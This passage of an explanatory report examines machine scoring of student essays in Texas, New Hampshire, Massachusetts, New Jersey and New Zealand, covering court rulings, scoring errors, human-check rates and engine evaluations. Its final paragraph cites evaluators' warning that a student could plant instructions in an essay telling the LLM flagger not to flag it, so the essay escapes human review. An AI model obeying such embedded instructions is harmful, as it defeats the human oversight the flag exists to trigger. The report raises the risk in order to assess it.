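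The court held that only expert testimony could show that the scoring was unreliable. It added that among more than three million tests, chance alone would produce some strange results. Chance is a good explanation for an isolated oddity at one school, but a poor one for the third-grade results of 2025, when scores rose on about 70% of the tests submitted for rescoring across the state. The court, however, was reviewing evidence from a 2024 hearing.

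The districts also pointed out that many of the tests they submitted for rescoring had come back with higher scores. The court replied that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" This is true of a single essay, but the argument is weaker over many essays because the state trains the engine to predict human scores and adopts the human score when it is higher. If people consistently scored a random sample of essays higher than the engine did, that would be evidence against the engine, whatever the "right" scores were.

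The rest of the court's reasoning was mostly about state law and the legislature's decisions, not accuracy. Texas law does not specify whether people or machines must score STAAR. It requires an independent body to judge the tests valid and reliable, and the court found that the advisory committee had done so. The court also saw machine scoring as a consequence of the legislature's decisions. Lawmakers had limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points and required results within 21 days. In 2024 that meant scoring about 15.8 million written answers in all subjects, and lawmakers had apparently not provided the extra money to do it by hand.

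A dissenting judge agreed that the ratings should be released but would have let the districts gather more evidence first. The districts had asked for figures on rescore requests from 2021 to 2024 and for essay scores by school and type of student. The majority compared this to fishing in a pond of millions of test answers. The request was broad, but a list of the state's 2,758 rescore requests from spring 2024, with the old score, new score and original scorer of each, would have fit in one spreadsheet. The court could have learned more about the engine from that list than it did from the administrators' testimony.

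Morath released the 2024 and 2025 ratings together that August, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

### What lawmakers did about scoring

The dispute then moved to the legislature, which was meeting in special session that summer to decide whether to replace STAAR. Garcia Hernandez's bill, filed in the House, would have banned the use of artificial intelligence to score the written answers. Elizalde told the Dallas Morning News that the solution was not necessarily to stop using scoring engines, and asked for changes that would give districts and families confidence in them.

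House Bill 8, the law that replaces STAAR, came closer to her position by providing for automatic rescoring and giving teachers a role in setting the grading standards.

Automatic rescoring helps families who would never risk $50, but the agency's current rule covers only students one point below a performance level. Many of the Dallas third graders gained four points or more when their essays were rescored. A child whose score is too low by that much can easily fall more than one point short of the next level, and would still need a teacher to notice the error and a district willing to pay for a second reading.

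## New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New Zealand since 2024

While Texas schools were contesting their scores, other school systems were changing how much of their students' writing people read.

| Programme | Share people read | Which answers they read |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, before 2024 | 15–25% | Unusual or borderline answers |
| New Hampshire, 2024 | All | All |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | About 10% | Second reads as a check |
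| New Jersey, 2026 | About 25% (planned) | Unusual or borderline answers |
| New Zealand, May 2025 | 36% | Scores near the pass mark or with low confidence |
| New Zealand, May 2026 | About 30% | The same, plus safety concerns and some very low or high scores |

### A year of human scoring in New Hampshire

New Hampshire had used machine scoring for at least five years when it went back to human scorers for its 2024 writing tests in grades 3 to 8. It switched because Cambium had not yet trained its engine to score the state's new essay questions, which were written with help from teachers, as Gibson reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*. The new questions were also more varied, and some asked for a story instead of an argument.

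A year of human scoring is expensive, but it produces good training material. The Texas engine was first trained on field-test essays, some of them two years old, while New Hampshire's would be trained on essays from the real test. Each student also got a question at random, so the essays on each question should come from a representative group of students. But a small state that divides its students among several questions has fewer essays on each.

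Officials expected to return to machine scoring after that one year. Whether they did is unclear.

### The scoring error in Massachusetts

In 2025 Massachusetts found that its scoring engine had given wrong scores to roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the MCAS, the state test. The state's education department blamed a "temporary technical issue", according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The department said the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That average is inconsistent with the total, because 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Perhaps one or two was typical and a few large districts had many more.

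A teacher in Lowell noticed the scoring problem in mid-July, according to an automated summary of *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, thought one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. She gave a third essay, which had received a zero, 6 out of 7. Essays in grades 3 to 5 can earn up to 4 points for developing ideas and 3 for conventions, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*.

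It is less clear what the engine did wrong. The vendor ClassCloud reported in its school technology newsletter that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine took off points without good reason, for example when a student quoted the passage without quotation marks. But young children often leave out quotation marks, so a general rule penalizing this would probably have affected far more than one essay in 500. The state's description fits better with a brief fault or one that affected a single batch of essays.

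People were already reading some of the essays, 10% of them according to Kang's *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*. If the contractor, Cognia, had chosen those essays at random, about 140 of the wrongly scored ones should have been among them. The phrase "technical issue" does not explain why nobody noticed. Perhaps the second readers corrected these scores and nobody asked why the engine had been so far off. Among 75,000 second reads, 140 bad scores would have lowered the agreement rate by no more than 0.2 of a percentage point. Or the fault may have arisen after the second reads, for example when scores moved from one computer system to another.

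If people read the essays and missed the pattern, the state could require someone to investigate whenever a person's score and the engine's differ by four points or more. If the scores changed later, the state would need to compare the scores it reports with those the engine produced.

Cognia rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others, and the matter was settled in early August. The batches had to be large to be reassuring, because with one error in about 540 essays, a batch of 500 has a 39% chance of containing no errors.

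The error was discovered because Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results each year and gives them time to report scores that look wrong. Teachers could compare an essay with its score before the results were final, and unlike in Texas, they did not risk a fee. But this safeguard depended on someone looking closely, and apparently nobody in the other 144 districts had reported a problem.

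Kang objected to machine scoring altogether, pointing out that schools would not accept an essay written by ChatGPT. The comparison is weak, because the test is meant to measure only the student's ability. Kang's point about incentives is stronger. The state can penalise districts for low scores, so schools suffer when the scoring goes wrong, while the department that chose the engine has little to lose.

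### New Jersey's new tests

New Jersey changed its tests and its contractor for spring 2026. Cambium replaced Pearson under a two-year, $58.7 million contract, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. In its proposal, Cambium assumed that people would score 25% of the answers, more than the year before, when Pearson's engine alone scored about 90% of essays. But around 2016, a person and an engine both scored every essay, and another person read it if the two scores were far apart.

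Michael Yaple, a spokesman for the state education department, said that "unusual" or "borderline" answers would go to a person. Measurement Incorporated, the company behind the PEG engine, was to train and supply the human scorers. Yaple also mentioned regular checks that the engine's scores matched human scores, but did not say how many answers the state would choose at random. If nearly all of the 25% scored by people were unusual or borderline, the state could learn little from their scores about the other 75%, as in Utah.

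Cambium planned to train its engine on practice tests from October and November 2025, whereas Pearson had trained its engine partly on answers from the live test. Students have less reason to try hard on a practice test, so the new engine may have learned from less suitable examples, unless Cambium retrained it during the live test, as it does in Texas.

The New Jersey Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, opposes high-stakes testing. Its president, Steve Beatty, said that if the tests continued, trained educators should score them. He worried that a student would fail and only later learn of an error, and he wanted a person to check the writing of every student who failed.

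That second proposal would be affordable for the graduation test. In 2026, 24.9% of students who took it did not meet the standard in English, so having people read all their essays would take about as much human scoring as Cambium had already assumed for the tests as a whole. People would have read some of those essays anyway. Like the automatic rescores in Texas, though, this check would find only the errors that hurt students.

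Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a consulting firm, was comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of writing. New Jersey had exceeded that share but planned to stay within it. Julie Borst of Save Our Schools New Jersey, an advocacy group, feared that students with an unusual style would get lower scores, and said of machine scoring that many parents "have no idea this is a thing". New Jersey officials would not discuss the disputed scores in Texas, although the state's new education commissioner, Lily Laux, had helped design the Texas tests.

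The new tests were adaptive and used a new scale, so New Jersey had to set new passing scores before it could report any 2026 results, according to a presentation by the New Jersey Department of Education (2026). The resulting delay had little to do with essays. The state board approved the passing score for the graduation test in August. The share of students who passed in English was 6.2 percentage points lower than in 2025, according to NJ21st's *New Test, New Rules* (2026).

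Preliminary results for the lower grades followed in September, and Chalkbeat's *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026) reported the headline figure. Families in Newark, the state's largest city, had to wait until about 7 October for their children's scores, according to Chalkbeat's *Newark’s delayed state test scores should reach families in October* (2026). Teachers there started the school year without the results the district normally uses to plan their training, so they did not benefit from any time the engine saved in the spring.

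The test, the scale and the passing score all changed at once, so the lower English results are not evidence for or against the engine. Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026) warned readers about comparing the scores with earlier ones.

New Jersey's writing unit has a single task and is not adaptive, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. People could score the essay without holding up the rest of the test, so the Ohio argument that adaptive testing requires machine scoring does not apply to it.

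### New Zealand's checks near the pass mark

New Zealand uses machine scoring for its Literacy Writing assessment, a pass-or-fail test that counts towards the NCEA, the national school qualification. Students usually first take it in Year 10, at about age 14, and can retake it if they fail. Each student writes two pieces, which get separate scores from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure.

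The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) tested a scoring engine on more than 36,000 pieces of writing from 2024 that people had already marked. Students kept the human marks. The engine agreed with the human markers about 80% of the time, according to a March 2025 email from NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, which NZQA later released. Klinkum compared this with three indirect measures of how often human markers agree with each other, which ranged from 75% to 87%. Those measures came from other kinds of assessment, so the comparison is rough.

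In the same email, Klinkum estimated how much human checks would raise agreement if 50,000 students took the test. Checking the 5,000 responses closest to the pass mark would raise it to 83%, and checking 20,000 would raise it to 93%. These estimates describe the whole process, not the engine, because a human mark replaces the engine's and every checked response therefore counts as agreement. If people checked every response, agreement would be 100% however bad the engine was. Even at 93%, about 3,500 of the 50,000 students would have a result that a human marker might not have given.

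NZQA used machine scoring for live results in May 2025, when more than 55,000 students took the test. Klinkum had told RNZ (2025) that people would check scores on both sides of the pass mark, and that the human mark would prevail. NZQA reported that 43 experienced markers read the work of 20,128 students, or 36%, without seeing the engine's scores. They also read any response whose score had low confidence, for example because the response was repetitive or very short. If either of a student's two pieces qualified for a human reading, markers read both.

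New Zealand mostly sends people the essays on which a mistake would change the result, while Texas sends them the essays that the engine scored with the least confidence. New Zealand's rule is also fairer than the automatic rescores in Texas, which cover only students just below a performance level, because a human reading in New Zealand can turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass.

The rule does not protect a student whose score is badly wrong. If the engine gave a good essay a score close to zero, as happened to the child in Lowell, that score would be far below the pass mark and outside the range that people check. The student would then depend on the low-confidence flag.

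A commercial engine did the live scoring in 2025 while NZQA developed its own, according to *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026). NZQA reported that the engine, apparently the commercial one, gave the same score as human markers 64.9% of the time in May 2025. Dong and colleagues found that NZQA's own engine matched human markers on 79.7% of scores from the same session, but they had merged scores of 0 and 1, which makes agreement slightly easier.

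NZQA's engine took over scoring in May 2026. People were to read about 16,500 students' scripts, about 30% of the total. About 10,000 of these scored near the pass mark, and about 5,500 had a warning for low confidence or a safety concern. Up to 1,000 more had very low or very high scores and were chosen partly to provide better examples for retraining the engine.

*NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), an independent evaluation, found that the engine gave the same score as a person 79.6% of the time and was within one point 99.8% of the time. Small differences added up, so the engine matched people's total for a piece of writing (out of 16) 40% of the time, and its average total was 0.29 of a point lower. QWK for accuracy, which covers spelling, grammar and punctuation, was below the usual American minimum of 0.70 on three of the four questions. This is not a clear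 failure, because NZQA deliberately gave people difficult scripts to read.

The engine also had trouble separating a student's strengths from their weaknesses, as the CRASE engine did in Australia. Its scores for content, language and structure had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 with each other, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human markers' scores.

Agreement was about the same for Māori and non-Māori students, and for Pacific and non-Pacific students. The figures for three socioeconomic groups seem to be a mistake. These groups cover about 28,000 of the 32,000 answers and have exact agreement of only 70% to 74%, so the overall rate could not reach 79.6% even if every other answer matched. The figures would fit the September 2025 session, where the overall rate was 72.7%.

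NZQA does not check a random sample of scripts. Markers in New Zealand read a larger share of students' writing than markers in any of the three American states normally do, but without a random sample NZQA has no good estimate of the engine's accuracy on the 70% that nobody reads. Dong and Darr suggested adding 500 to 1,000 scripts chosen at random. A sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to be useful, and would add only 6% to the markers' work.

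The evaluation's proposal for scripts near the pass mark is less convincing. Because agreement on these scripts was high, it suggested that NZQA could check fewer of them or let markers see the engine's scores. But one point can decide whether a student near the boundary passes, so blind marking matters most there. Before cutting these checks, NZQA should publish how often they changed a student's result, which the evaluation does not report.

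In the engine's first live run, staff also manually downloaded students' responses and cleaned up the files before scoring, according to the *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) by ClearPoint, a technology consultancy. ClearPoint warned that the cleaning could alter the data. It also found that NZQA had no way to score responses with an earlier version of the engine. NZQA intends to retrain the engine before each major session, so it could struggle to reproduce a score that a student disputes.

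New Zealand adopted machine scoring more for speed than for savings. NZQA says the engine and other improvements brought out the 2025 results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner than in 2024. NZQA's *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025) says this gives students who failed more time to prepare for their next attempt. Klinkum expected no savings in the short to medium term, because connecting the engine to existing systems would cost more than NZQA saved on markers. Opposition continues, and in September 2026 a union warned of the risks, according to the Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*.

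### How many states do this, and with what kind of engine

There is no reliable count of the US states that now score most essays by machine. Motherboard counted at least 21 in 2019, but that included states where the engine was only the second scorer, and since then some states have started machine scoring and others have stopped. Texas, Ohio, Massachusetts and New Jersey all relied mainly on engines in 2025 or 2026, so the number is at least four and probably a good deal higher.

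There is no good evidence that any state uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to produce the scores it reports. Yaple said that Cambium's engine for New Jersey does not use generative AI, and Texas officials say the same about theirs. News reports about Massachusetts call its engine AI, but that term can mean anything from a simple scoring formula to a chatbot.

New Zealand's engine uses DeBERTa-v3-large, according to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026). This Microsoft language model learned patterns of English from a large body of text, and NZQA trained it further on marked scripts. It uses the order and context of words, while older engines rely more on measured features such as sentence variety. It is closer to a chatbot than the older American engines are, but it only predicts scores and cannot hold a conversation or follow instructions.

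NZQA does use a large language model for two other jobs, one of which is writing explanations of scores. ClearPoint wanted NZQA to test these explanations thoroughly. This testing is justified because a convincing explanation from one model may not reflect how another model arrived at the score.

The language model's other job is to flag scripts that may be off topic or raise a safety concern, so that a person reads them. The human mark then replaces the engine's, so the model indirectly affects some reported scores. Dong and Darr were unsure whether it would detect that a student had copied out the question or the marking criteria. They also pointed out that a student could write instructions in an essay telling the model not to flag it. They thought this unlikely, because few students would know how the system works, but a student who succeeded could avoid a human reading.
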